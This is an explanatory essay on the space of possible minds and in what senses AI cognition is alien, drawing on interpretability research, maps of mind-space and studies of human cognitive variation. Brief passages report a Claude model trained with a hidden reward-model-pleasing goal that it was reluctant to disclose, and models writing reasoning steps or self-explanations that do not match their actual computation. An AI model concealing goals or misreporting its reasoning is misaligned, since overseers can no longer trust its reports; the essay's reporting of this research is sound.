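# The Space of Possible Minds and How Alien AI Cognition Is

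## What does it mean to call an AI mind alien?

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist, arranged by similarity. Human minds take up one part of it, and the minds of other animals take up more. AI systems may be another kind of mind, or many kinds. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made AI's place in this space a pressing question, because they converse fluently in human languages using machinery that has little in common with a brain. People often call them alien for that reason, but the word can mean several things, and a system can be alien in one respect and familiar in another.

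### One sum, two ways of adding

An adult adding 36 + 59 in their head can use the school routine (6 and 9 make 15, keep the 5, carry the 1) or round, adding 36 + 60 to get 96 and then subtracting 1 to get 95. *Decade effects in mental addition* (Neth and Payne, 2025) explains that people use both methods, along with counting and recall. Carrying is slower and produces more mistakes. In the paper's own experiments, 21 students added lists of single digits, and the lists that passed through round numbers were easier. When the students could see two digits at a time, they chose an order that landed on the tens.

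When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, answers 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the activity inside the model and describes two paths running in parallel. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they yield 95. The last digit comes from a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also know by heart. In a text where the model was using the "6 plus 9" entry to predict the year 1995, the researchers swapped in "9 plus 9", and the prediction changed to 1998.

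The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the trace showed the same two paths as before, not that procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately, with no hints about method. People also misdescribe their own thinking, so a false report is not strange in itself, but this one accurately describes a method people use instead of the model's own.

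The tracing technique captures only a fraction of what the model computes, as Anthropic acknowledges, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The evidence also comes from only one model, which newer ones have long since surpassed.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function and passes the result on. Every connection between units has a strength, or weight. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary bank whose credit-scoring network has ten layers of 128 units, with about 150,000 connections. During training, the program repeatedly compares the network's output with the wanted output, computes an error score and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nobody writes down the rules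 by which the finished network operates. The bank can show a rejected customer every number in the calculation and still be unable to explain her score. Language models have billions of weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

Text enters the model as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through its layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the lists as parallel streams, one per token, which each layer reads from and writes to. Components called attention heads move information from one stream to another. If a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", one type of head finds the earlier "cat" and uses the word after it to raise the probability of "sat".

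A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It gives a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's context window is the stretch of text and other input it can take into account at one time.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because those words go into the context window, later forward passes can build on them, and answers often improve. But the written steps may not match the computation that produces the answer. When Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard problem with a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that led to the suggested answer.

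Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of mostly human text. The resulting model can continue a legal contract or a ghost story equally well, and has no settled character. Post-training then shapes it towards wanted behaviour. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They describe the model in a chat as completing the Assistant's lines in a dialogue. The character that appears in the output, or persona, is worth distinguishing from the network that produces it because the two may differ in how human they are.

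An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the context window. The program may also give the model a database for long-term storage and files for its plans. Voyager, an early example that Millière and Buckner describe, used the model GPT-4 to explore the game Minecraft and saved the routines it worked out to a library for later use. So a question like "does it remember?" can have different answers for the model and the agent built around it.

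### Mind, cognition and consciousness

"Mind" and "cognition" here refer to how a system takes in, stores and combines information and uses it to produce behaviour. A language model does far more of this than a thermostat. Using these words leaves open whether the system is conscious, that is, whether it has any experiences.

How an AI model thinks and whether it is conscious are best treated as separate questions. Someone can find out how a model adds without first settling whether it is conscious. Sophisticated cognition and consciousness need not go together, and Millière and Buckner point out that researchers broadly agree that many animals without sophisticated cognitive abilities are conscious. A model's statements about itself are also a poor guide. A person's report of pain is ordinarily some evidence of pain, but a language model learned to imitate the way people talk, including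 how they report pain. There is also a dispute about whether the right computations would be enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs them. If so, a computer could in principle be conscious, but if biology matters in its own right, perhaps no present-day computer could be.

### Five senses of "alien"

An AI system can differ from people in its origin, profile of abilities, mechanisms, goals or concepts. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) separate several of these differences in *Xeno-Interpretability* and observe that people who call AI "alien" often have quite different properties in mind.

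AI minds are most easily called alien because of their origin. Human minds come from evolution and childhood, while those of language models come from repeated adjustment of weights on computer chips. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI uses the phrase "alien mind" partly in this sense. But an unusual origin doesn't settle how alien a mind is in other ways. The credit-scoring network that Cappelen and Dever imagine learned by matching human assessors' scores, and language models learn from text written mostly by people.

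A profile of abilities is alien when it combines strengths and weaknesses in a way that people's abilities do not. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), found that leading systems had reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but remained "jagged", failing at some seemingly simple tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, those tasks included counting objects and reasoning about physical space, which people who win Olympiad medals can generally do. Particular failures of this sort may disappear within months, so the overall unevenness matters more than any one of them. Greater ability alone does not make a profile alien, because a machine that beat everyone at everything by the same margin would still have a familiar pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

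The 36 + 59 example concerns mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches the same answer as a person, but not by the method taught in school. Not all neural networks add this way. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports that small networks with the same basic design as a language model, when trained on addition, implemented all the steps of carrying, from adding the digits in each column to placing the carried 1, with a particular part of the network for each step. It also offers some suggestive evidence of this in three larger language models. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) covers 29 accurate small models, which shared one algorithm but implemented it differently. In four of them, the researchers intervened directly on the carry. They were interested in sums such as 555555555 + 444444448, where every column but the last adds up to 9 and a single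 carry has to travel the whole way. These small networks compute the carry that Claude 3.5 Haiku only claimed to compute, so this part of their mechanism is much more familiar than Haiku's, although their origin is just as alien.

Alien goals are goals that people do not have. Anthropic's researchers studied a version of Claude that had learned to pursue a hidden goal of satisfying the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The model was reluctant to disclose this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found corresponding patterns inside it. People do not share this goal, but they can easily understand it because it resembles flattery. Researchers have not settled whether ordinary language models have goals of their own beneath the persona. Pierucci and colleagues recount a view, nicknamed the Shoggoth, that the network is itself an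 agent playing the part of the Assistant, with a psychology that could be inscrutable. Marks and colleagues discuss this view as a hypothesis, and Anthropic lists as an open question whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

A system has alien concepts when it sorts the world by distinctions that people do not make and perhaps could not grasp. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have such concepts. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may be an example. Millière and Buckner see some reason to think that it succeeded by finding features too complex for people to understand. But Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have some ordinary human concepts, even though it adds numbers in an odd way. When Anthropic's researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese,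 the same internal patterns for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and led to one for largeness.

### From data-driven science to chatbots

The phrase "alien intelligence" is older than the current language models. Millière and Buckner, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nickles, trace it to discussions of deep learning in fields like biology and fundamental physics, where the data had become too complex for people to analyse unaided. The mood of those discussions was partly influenced by a 2008 prediction from Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, which is recalled in an article excerpted on the NOMIS Foundation's website. Anderson argued that with so much data, and computers so good at finding relationships in it, scientists would stop looking for causes and make do with correlations. His prediction drew on a much older hope for a science free of the human point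 of view, which Millière and Buckner trace to rationalists like Descartes. On this view, an alien intelligence was welcome because it would lack our biases.

In that setting the phrase was useful. A biologist may have no idea how AlphaFold arrives at a structure, but can check the structure against an experiment, and most people accept prediction and control as aims of science. Popular articles, blogs and social media posts then began to use the same phrase for chatbots, where Millière and Buckner think it lost its meaning. Nobody had stated a standard for judging whether a language model's conversation is intelligent in an alien way. They call the label an "almost complete dodge" of the philosophical questions, because people who use it take fluent behaviour as proof of intelligence and then declare the cause of that behaviour to be beyond our understanding.

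Millière and Buckner object that a model judged by its behaviour might be reciting answers from its training data, like a student who has memorised the answer key. A purely behavioural standard also cannot distinguish the intelligence of two systems that behave alike, even if one learned from far fewer examples or reached its answers by a different procedure. Tests designed for people do not help much either, since they rest on assumptions about how people solve them. In one study that Millière and Buckner cite, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader can track another person's false belief. In another, small changes to such stories made performance fall sharply. They conclude that people should resist the term until someone explains it in a way that allows proper testing.

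This seems right about the bare phrase, but it has less force against a claim that says in what respect an AI is alien. "Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by a method that schools do not teach" is a claim about mechanism, and researchers tested it by intervening on the mechanism, the kind of evidence Millière and Buckner ask for. Millière and Buckner don't dismiss the systems themselves, and in the first part of their survey they argue that the success of language models upsets several long-held assumptions about neural networks.

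Training on human writing shapes what a language model outputs but does not require it to work as a human brain does, because writing mostly records what people concluded and seldom how their brains got there. A model learning to complete "36 + 59 =" can use any procedure that produces 95. Even when the text spells out the carrying, a model can learn to reproduce the explanation without adding that way. This weakens another objection to the label "alien", that whatever models learn from human writing must be human, though these critics do not rest their case on it.

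Linguists have had a version of this argument. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on the use of language models in the study of language, addresses the charge that whatever the models have learned is irreducibly alien. Several of the commentators drew on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A match in what two systems compute does not establish a match at the other two levels. The reply does not accept the intuition that an alien brain would therefore have nothing to teach us about our own.

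The evidence on grammar gives them some support. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers altered an early language model's internal record of whether a word lay inside a relative clause. The model, BERT, then shifted its choice between singular and plural verbs in the way linguistic theory predicts, which suggests that it was using the clause boundary to choose the verb, much as a grammarian would. Millière and Buckner think language models may capture parts of how people process language, though the models need orders of magnitude more training data than a person does and generalise less well to unfamiliar material. They call even this speculative, because such experiments can often support more than one account of what a network represents, and these accounts may contradict each other.

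## Can the space of possible minds be mapped?

Calling one mind more alien than another implies a distance between them, which has to be measured along some dimension. A language model is closer to people than an octopus is in its ability to converse, but further away in that it has no body. Since the 1980s, several researchers and writers have tried to draw a map that would make such comparisons meaningful. They disagree about which dimensions to use, and some of their maps are more like pictures or lists.

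### Many boundaries instead of one

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham. His 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*, begins with how varied minds already are. Adults differ from infants, people differ from chimpanzees and mice, and two identical computers behave differently when they run different programs. Sloman expected the space to have many discontinuities and many extremes. He rejected both the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without, and the usual alternative, a smooth scale from thermostats to people.

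*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) lists fifteen divisions that Sloman proposed. Some concern machinery, such as whether a system works serially or in parallel. Others concern abilities, such as modelling other agents, drawing logical inferences or postponing a goal. A thermostat has something like a goal, its set temperature, but it can't postpone it as a person saving for a house can. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do and then explain how each system's design makes those abilities possible.

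Sloman (2010) later paired designs with niches, which are sets of requirements that a mind has to meet, and wanted to know which designs meet which requirements. For example, a pupil who carries digits as taught in school and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses two parallel paths, both meet the requirement of adding 36 and 59 correctly. They share a place on a map of requirements but not on a map of designs, so judging how alien a system is requires both maps.

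Sloman also complained of a "conceptual mess" around words like "conscious", which makes it hard to decide what a machine would need for those words to apply to it. *What Does A Sloman Want?* (2009), a commentary on his article, replied that trying to clear up the terminology before designing intelligent agents would be a complete waste of time. Engineers have since built language models without an agreed vocabulary for minds, which supports the commentary's view. But comparing those models with people and animals, unlike building them, goes badly when researchers mean different things by "memory" or "goal".

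Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, took a looser approach in *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a post on his blog The Technium. He listed nearly thirty kinds of mind, including a human mind running very fast, a mind with access to its own source code, general intelligence without self-awareness, and a hive mind made of smaller minds. He says the items are in no order and may contradict each other. The list helps readers imagine different minds, but it has no dimensions for comparing them, so it can't be used to judge whether the hive mind is closer to ours than the fast human mind is. Kelly does offer one general principle, that a mind that is better in some respects will be worse in others.

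### Counting minds

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treats a mind as a program that would show intelligence if it had a suitable body, real or simulated. Computers store programs as strings of 0s and 1s, and any such string can be read as a whole number, so every mind has its own number.

His proof that there are infinitely many minds starts with a mind whose favourite number is 7. A copy is made that differs only in having 8 as its favourite number. He counts the copy as a different mind because he considers knowing one different fact enough. The same step gives a mind that prefers 9, and so on without end. Each mind corresponds to a different whole number, so the set is also countable, which means its members could in principle be put in a numbered list. A second proof uses minds that differ in speed. One pauses for a nanosecond after every computing step,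 another for two nanoseconds, another for three, and so on.

A program could list all possible minds by going through the whole numbers and keeping each one that encodes a mind, but it would need a test for being a mind. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the test, though this would presumably miss minds that take longer to show any intelligence.

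Yampolskiy's proofs are sound on his definition of a mind, but they establish little about variety. The first would hold even if infinitely many minds differed only in their favourite numbers. His bolder claim is that no human could ever fully understand some minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. But understanding a thing rarely requires a separate brain state for each of its states. Someone who knows how a car's mileage counter works understands a counter with a thousand digits just as well. Yampolskiy says elsewhere in the paper that one mind understands another's function if it can accurately predict the other's output, and a smaller mind could sometimes do that.

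Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, drew the best-known picture of the space in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He shows minds in general as a sphere. All human beings fit into a tiny dot inside it, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. The dot sits inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than us but would still be recognisable as people. The ellipse sits inside a region of posthuman minds, which are whatever transhumans might grow into. The rest of the sphere includes possible AI systems too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere is part of a larger space of optimisation processes, where Yudkowsky puts natural selection, since it produces complex designs without being a mind.

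These regions have no labelled axes. In a 2008 version that Yampolskiy quotes, the region around the human circle contains all biological life instead of transhumans. The two pictures don't conflict, but nobody could use either to tell whether a particular chatbot is closer to people than a bee is.

The picture does support a warning against generalising about all minds, and Yudkowsky backs the warning with a counting argument. He considers only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. The number of possible strings doubles with each extra bit, so there are two to the trillionth power strings of exactly a trillion bits, a number about 300 billion digits long. Including the shorter strings roughly doubles the total, which makes no difference at this scale. A single exception would make a claim about all minds false, so such a claim has about two to the trillionth power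 chances to fail, while a claim that at least one mind does something has the same number of chances to be true.

Many of those strings would not encode anything like a mind, but this barely weakens the argument. If only one string in two to the power of one billion encoded a mind, there would still be two to the power of 999 billion minds.

A bigger qualification is that the chances aren't independent of one another. Some claims are mathematically true of every program, however many programs there are. For example, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program will ever stop running. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying only that the space contains a mind with almost any *logically consistent* property. He is arguing against claims that people reach by imagining themselves in the machine's place, such as the claim that any intelligent being would get bored with a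 repetitive task. The argument works well against those claims. It is also compatible with Nick Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which is a claim about what could exist.

But none of this shows that a given AI system is alien. Almost every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, but library books are readable because people wrote them. AI systems aren't picked at random either. Engineers choose a network design and train it, mostly on human text. How alien the result is likely to be depends on which regions of the space training reaches and how often, which the count leaves out because it treats every string alike. The count also supports the opposite claim just as strongly, since the claim that at least one machine mind is almost exactly like yours has the same two to the trillionth power chances to be true.

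In Yampolskiy's version, the set of possible minds is infinite, so they can't even be given equal probabilities. The probabilities must add up to one, but the total would be zero if each mind had probability zero, and infinite if each had the same probability above zero. Yampolskiy expects a future science of minds to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds", but "most" has no clear meaning here until someone says how to weight the minds. Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits avoids this problem by making the set finite, though the limit is arbitrary.

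The addition experiments give some direct evidence about which methods training produces. All 29 small networks learned to carry, despite the enormous number of possible weight settings, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. Even on the same task, training can evidently produce methods close to human ones or some way from them, and only experiments show which has happened.

Yudkowsky also remarks that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. That may be true across all the minds anyone could build, but it doesn't follow for today's language models, which share a basic design and have learned from much the same text.

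### The void of inscrutability

In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, took up Sloman's phrase but asked instead how consciousness is distributed through the space. He suspected that aspects of consciousness that occur together in people could occur separately in a machine. For example, an AI might be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be incapable of suffering.

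In 2020, Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton divided animal consciousness into five dimensions, which Shanahan (2024) lists in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*. Perceptual richness concerns how much detail an animal experiences, and evaluative richness concerns how things feel good or bad to it. Integration at a time is the unity of its experience at one moment, integration across time is the joining of one moment to the next, and self-consciousness is awareness of itself as distinct from the world. An animal could rate high on one dimension and low on another, so there may be no single answer to which of two species is "more conscious".

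In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) treats capacity for consciousness as a single axis and plots it against human-likeness. A brick is in the bottom left-hand corner, with no human-likeness and no consciousness. The bottom right-hand corner would hold entities that are highly conscious and very unlike people. He leaves it empty and calls it the void of inscrutability.

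To explain why, Shanahan imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as that of a whole human society, but which nobody can make any sense of. He would put it with the brick because the language of consciousness doesn't apply to it, not because anyone has found that it lacks experiences. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to say that the entity might be conscious in some way closed to us, or might be no more conscious than the brick, and that we could never know which.

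The reasoning comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. If a word stood for a sensation so private that nobody else could judge whether the speaker had used it correctly, there would be no difference between correct and incorrect use, and the word would have no meaning. Words like "pain" do have meaning, so they must get it from what people share, including bodies, brains and behaviour. On this view, we learn to talk about consciousness by living among other people, and we extend that talk to animals when we can see some purpose in what they do. We would have no basis for applying it to an entity whose behaviour showed no purpose we could ever discern. Shanahan stresses that this argument doesn't make consciousness an illusion.

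Shanahan's practical question about a strange entity is whether anyone could "engineer an encounter" with it. With an octopus this is fairly easy, because a scuba diver can follow it around and hand it things. His harder case is a featureless white cube found on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it amount to a computation, and then that the computation simulates a small world with an agent moving around in it. Engineers work out how to insert an object into that world and control it. They still don't know whether the agent is conscious, but they can now interact with it and start to find out.

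Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" suggests a reply. Nagel concluded that there are facts no human language can express. On this view, our vocabulary limits only what we can say, so an entity could suffer terribly even if no one could ever apply the word "suffer" to it. David Chalmers makes the related claim that even complete physical knowledge of other creatures would leave us uncertain whether they are conscious. Shanahan quotes this claim as an example of the intuition he opposes.

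The cube seems to help Nagel's side. Before the scientists decoded it, people had no use for the language of consciousness in describing it, and afterwards they might. Yet the cube hadn't changed, and it is natural to say that whatever the scientists found had been there all along. Shanahan can answer that an encounter only has to be possible in principle, so the cube was never inscrutable. That keeps his position consistent, but nobody looking at a baffling object can tell whether it is permanently inscrutable or just not decoded yet, so nobody could confidently class it with the brick. In practice, an observer who accepts Shanahan's view would be about as unsure as one who accepts Nagel's. They would still disagree about whether there is a hidden fact to be unsure of. That depends on whether the public use of "conscious" is all there is to its meaning, which philosophers have not settled.

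The dispute matters less for cognition than it might appear. Shanahan notes that his inscrutable entity might lie far from the brick on a third axis, for complexity. Even if he is right to leave the corner empty, there could be plenty of alien cognition, though it would make no sense to describe it as alien consciousness.

Shanahan places language models at the very edge of the void. They are very human-like in their command of language, but he thinks they are otherwise more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, because those animals have bodies and share our evolutionary history. He adds that a model's existence in time is oddly fragmented. A year earlier he had argued that a simple chatbot wasn't even a candidate for consciousness, since nobody can be with it in a shared world. It's hard to say whether the point on the map moved between the two papers, because neither axis has a scale.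 A single axis of human-likeness also can't show that a system is close to us in language and far from us in body. Shanahan himself calls the diagram philosophically problematic and says its purpose is purely rhetorical.

### Measuring real systems

A useful map would have measurable axes and a procedure for placing real systems on them. It would also make predictions. Chemists accepted the periodic table partly because its gaps predicted elements that nobody had found yet.

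Yampolskiy quotes an earlier proposal by Ivan Havel for an "intelligence space" with one axis for every conceivable ability, human or otherwise, in which each person or machine would be a point. Nobody could fill in such a map, because nobody can list every conceivable ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) makes the task manageable by taking its list of abilities from research on humans. This Google DeepMind paper aims to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it takes to mean roughly matching the full range of human cognitive abilities.

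One proposal is to measure AI systems on ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, researchers would give a system a wide range of tasks, using private questions that could not have been in its training data. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms, and the ten scores would make up its cognitive profile.

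This kind of profile comes much closer to a working map than a picture of nested circles does, and it can help show whether an AI system has an alien mix of abilities. It would show, for instance, if a system beat 99 per cent of people at reasoning but only 20 per cent at learning. So far, though, the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also report large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so several of the axes cannot yet be measured well.

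Placing a system on a map also requires deciding what counts as part of it. A language model with a search engine and a calculator will score differently from the same model alone. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they accept the awkward result that a model's apparent intelligence depends on the software around it. If the system can look up historical events, a test of its memory for them measures how well it searches. They recommend giving the human comparison group the same tools.

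In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk summary, Ball objects to using the human mind as the standard for other minds. He thinks it encourages people to read human traits into AI and to devalue human thought by treating it as mechanical. His objection is strongest where an AI system has abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of lidar, which senses distance with laser light, and the direct generation of images. They concede that AI systems will certainly develop abilities that don't fit neatly into their ten faculties. Percentile scores also can't distinguish a system slightly better than everyone in the sample from one that is vastly better, since both would score 100. Comparison with humans is still reasonable for the narrower purpose of finding where an AI system matches people and where it falls short.

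The framework also deliberately measures only what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Sloman's second task, explaining abilities in terms of designs, would need a separate map.

All the maps are weakest at prediction. Kelly's trade-off principle is a prediction, but it holds at best between minds with similar resources, because newer AI systems have often improved on many abilities at once. Burnell and colleagues predict that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They say that researchers still have to test how the faculties relate to such tasks.

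Tests of human ability predict well partly because people who do well on one kind of test usually do fairly well on others. The International AI Safety Report found that leading AI systems have jagged abilities, which break that pattern. The ten faculties may well be good axes for AI systems too, but researchers would have to measure which abilities go together in these systems before a score on one axis could predict much about the rest.

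## How much do human minds differ from one another?

Yudkowsky drew all of humanity as one tiny dot among the possible minds. The size of that dot matters for any comparison with AI, because if people differ greatly, a system that seems unlike humans may only be unlike the humans someone had in mind. Psychologists have found people who lack mental images, people who rarely talk to themselves in their heads, and people who can't relive their own past. Most of them live ordinary lives, and many didn't know that others were different.

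### Minds without pictures

Almost 150 years ago, Francis Galton asked 100 intellectuals to picture their breakfast table from that morning. Some reported an image as clear as the real scene, while others reported no image at all. Psychologists now call the inability to form mental images aphantasia. They usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks people to imagine sixteen things, such as a friend's face, and to rate each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision).

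Wright, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities*, gave this questionnaire to 3,049 people without telling them beforehand that the study was about imagery. They found that 1.2 per cent scored 16. When they added data from earlier studies, for a total of 9,063 people, the figure was 0.9 per cent, and 6.1 per cent reported images about as vivid as sight. *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual imagery* reports only two people with the lowest score among 2,871. Studies that also count people with dim images get higher figures, often between 2 and 4 per cent. Wright and colleagues' new participants were mostly young women at university, so their percentages are only approximate for the general population.

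Two kinds of evidence suggest that people with aphantasia differ from others in their mental images, and not only in how modestly they describe them. In one test, researchers show a different picture to each eye, and the viewer sees the two pictures alternately. For most people, imagining one of the pictures beforehand makes it more likely to appear first. *Imagine, and you will find* describes an experiment in which people with aphantasia showed no such effect. Most people's pupils also shrink when they imagine something bright, and Wright and colleagues cite a study in which the pupils of people with aphantasia did not.

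Yet people without imagery often do well on tasks that seem to require it. In a mental rotation task, the viewer sees drawings of two objects at different angles and decides whether the objects are the same. People usually take longer when the angle between the drawings is larger, as if they were turning an image in their heads. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes MX, a man who suddenly became unable to picture his wife's face. He was as accurate on this task as a comparison group of ten people of similar age and occupation. He was slower overall, but his time stayed almost the same as the angle increased from 40 to 160 degrees. He said he compared the angles between the objects by eye.

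MX's response times are better evidence than his explanation. Some researchers suspect that people with aphantasia form images but have no conscious access to them. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* discusses an experiment that fits this idea, in which people with aphantasia judged things like whether a beaver or a fox is longer as accurately as other people, but more slowly. But if MX had been rotating a hidden image, he should have taken longer at larger angles, as the others did, and he didn't. He seems to have reached the same answers using a different method. However, he is only one man, and he lost his imagery as an adult, so people who never had any may do the task differently.

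### Inner speech, memory and pain

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech did worse on a test of verbal working memory and found it harder to judge whether words rhyme. But the two groups did equally well at switching between tasks, which earlier research had linked to giving oneself verbal reminders. According to the University of Copenhagen (2024), some participants said they tapped their index finger for one kind of task and their middle finger for another, which may have served as a reminder in place of words.

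Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name anendophasia for a complete lack of inner speech. A published commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the group differences but objects that they don't show that anyone has no inner speech at all. The objection is fair, because the experiments compared people who have less inner speech with people who have more. The prevalence is also unclear. IFLScience's *Anendophasia* gives a figure of 5 to 10 per cent for people without near-constant internal dialogue, but that group could include people who silently talk to themselves for half the day.

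Lupyan told Scientific American, in *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head*, that people are surprised to learn of this variation because they had assumed everyone was like them. That assumption is easy to keep because a person without imagery can take "picture a beach" as a figure of speech and carry on the conversation normally.

People also differ in how well they remember their own lives. In *Fragments of Self*, Salim, Dickson and Collings (2026) describe a 60-year-old military veteran who had never been able to recall much of his personal past. He knew about it mainly from what family and friends had told him. He went to a memory clinic only after recent conflicts had made him worry about dementia, and he scored 95 out of 100 on a general test of cognition. A scan found what was probably an air-gun pellet beneath his right eye socket, but he didn't remember the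 injury. The pellet makes the case harder to interpret, and one patient can't show how common this kind of memory is.

Many people with aphantasia have a milder version of this problem. In the brain-imaging study *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, participants with aphantasia rated their memories as vivid in 20 per cent of trials, compared with 86 per cent for other participants. But less vivid memories are not necessarily less accurate. *Real-world implications of aphantasia* found that eyewitnesses with aphantasia gave less complete accounts than other witnesses but made no more errors.

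Some people are born unable to feel pain. In one form, a faulty SCN9A gene disables a channel that pain-sensing nerve cells use to send signals. *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain* puts the number of people with the broader group of disorders at only a few hundred worldwide. Unlike aphantasia, the condition is dangerous. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists burns, broken bones and bitten tongues among the injuries that build up in affected children and shorten their lives.

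### Counting without many number words

People everywhere seem able to recognise groups of up to about three things and to judge roughly which of two larger groups has more, but they may need to learn number words to tell 14 things from 15. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have only three words for quantities, meaning roughly one, roughly two and many. An early study concluded that they did not represent exact quantities above three, but later researchers argued that the result depended on how the test was set up.

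da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, studied the Awetý, another Brazilian people, whose language has exactly twenty number words. The words are descriptions of hands and feet. The word for ten means "our hands are complete", and the word for twenty means the same of feet. Twelve Awetý speakers and twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese had to lay out as many wooden blocks as they had seen or as many as the knocks they had heard. With scattered blocks, the Awetý speakers were right 94.6 per cent of the time and the Portuguese speakers 97.5 per cent. When the numbers of knocks came in random order, the scores were 87.5 and 93.2 per cent. None of the differences was statistically reliable, but with so few participants the results don't establish that the groups are equal either.

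The tests also stopped at twenty, where the Awetý number words stop, so they can't show how people handle quantities they have no words for. A study of the Tsimane' of Bolivia, which da Silva Sinha and colleagues summarise, comes closer. The Tsimane' language has words for numbers beyond 40, but some speakers can count only to about 20. On harder matching tasks, these speakers seemed to switch from exact answers to estimates for quantities above their own limit. Because everyone spoke the same language, the difference must lie in what each person had learned. The number words themselves might not explain it, since people who can count further may also have had more practice with exact quantities. Learning to count also takes some children much longer than others. Children in industrialised societies usually pass a standard counting test by age four. *Verbal counting and the timing of number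 acquisition* (Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2022) found that Tsimane' children learn the list of number words later than American children.

### The case for a shared design

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that people share a single mental design despite their genetic differences. They compare organisms to engines. A mechanic can freely change the colour of a hose or fit a slightly better part, but a radically different part will stop the engine unless other parts change to match it. Tooby and Cosmides think complex mental abilities also consist of many interdependent parts and take hundreds or thousands of genes to build.

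Sexual reproduction makes it very hard for two different complex mental designs to coexist in one population. Suppose a few people had an unusual system for recognising faces that required 50 genes everyone else lacked. If one of them had a child with an ordinary partner, the child would get one copy of each gene and have a one-half chance of passing on each. If the genes were inherited independently, the chance of that child passing all 50 to a given grandchild would be one in 2<sup>50</sup>, or about one in a quadrillion. Genes that are close together on a chromosome are often inherited together, which improves the odds, but reproduction shuffles genes and separates them over the generations. Most descendants would lack some of the 50 genes. So a complex design can last only if nearly everyone carries all the genes for it.

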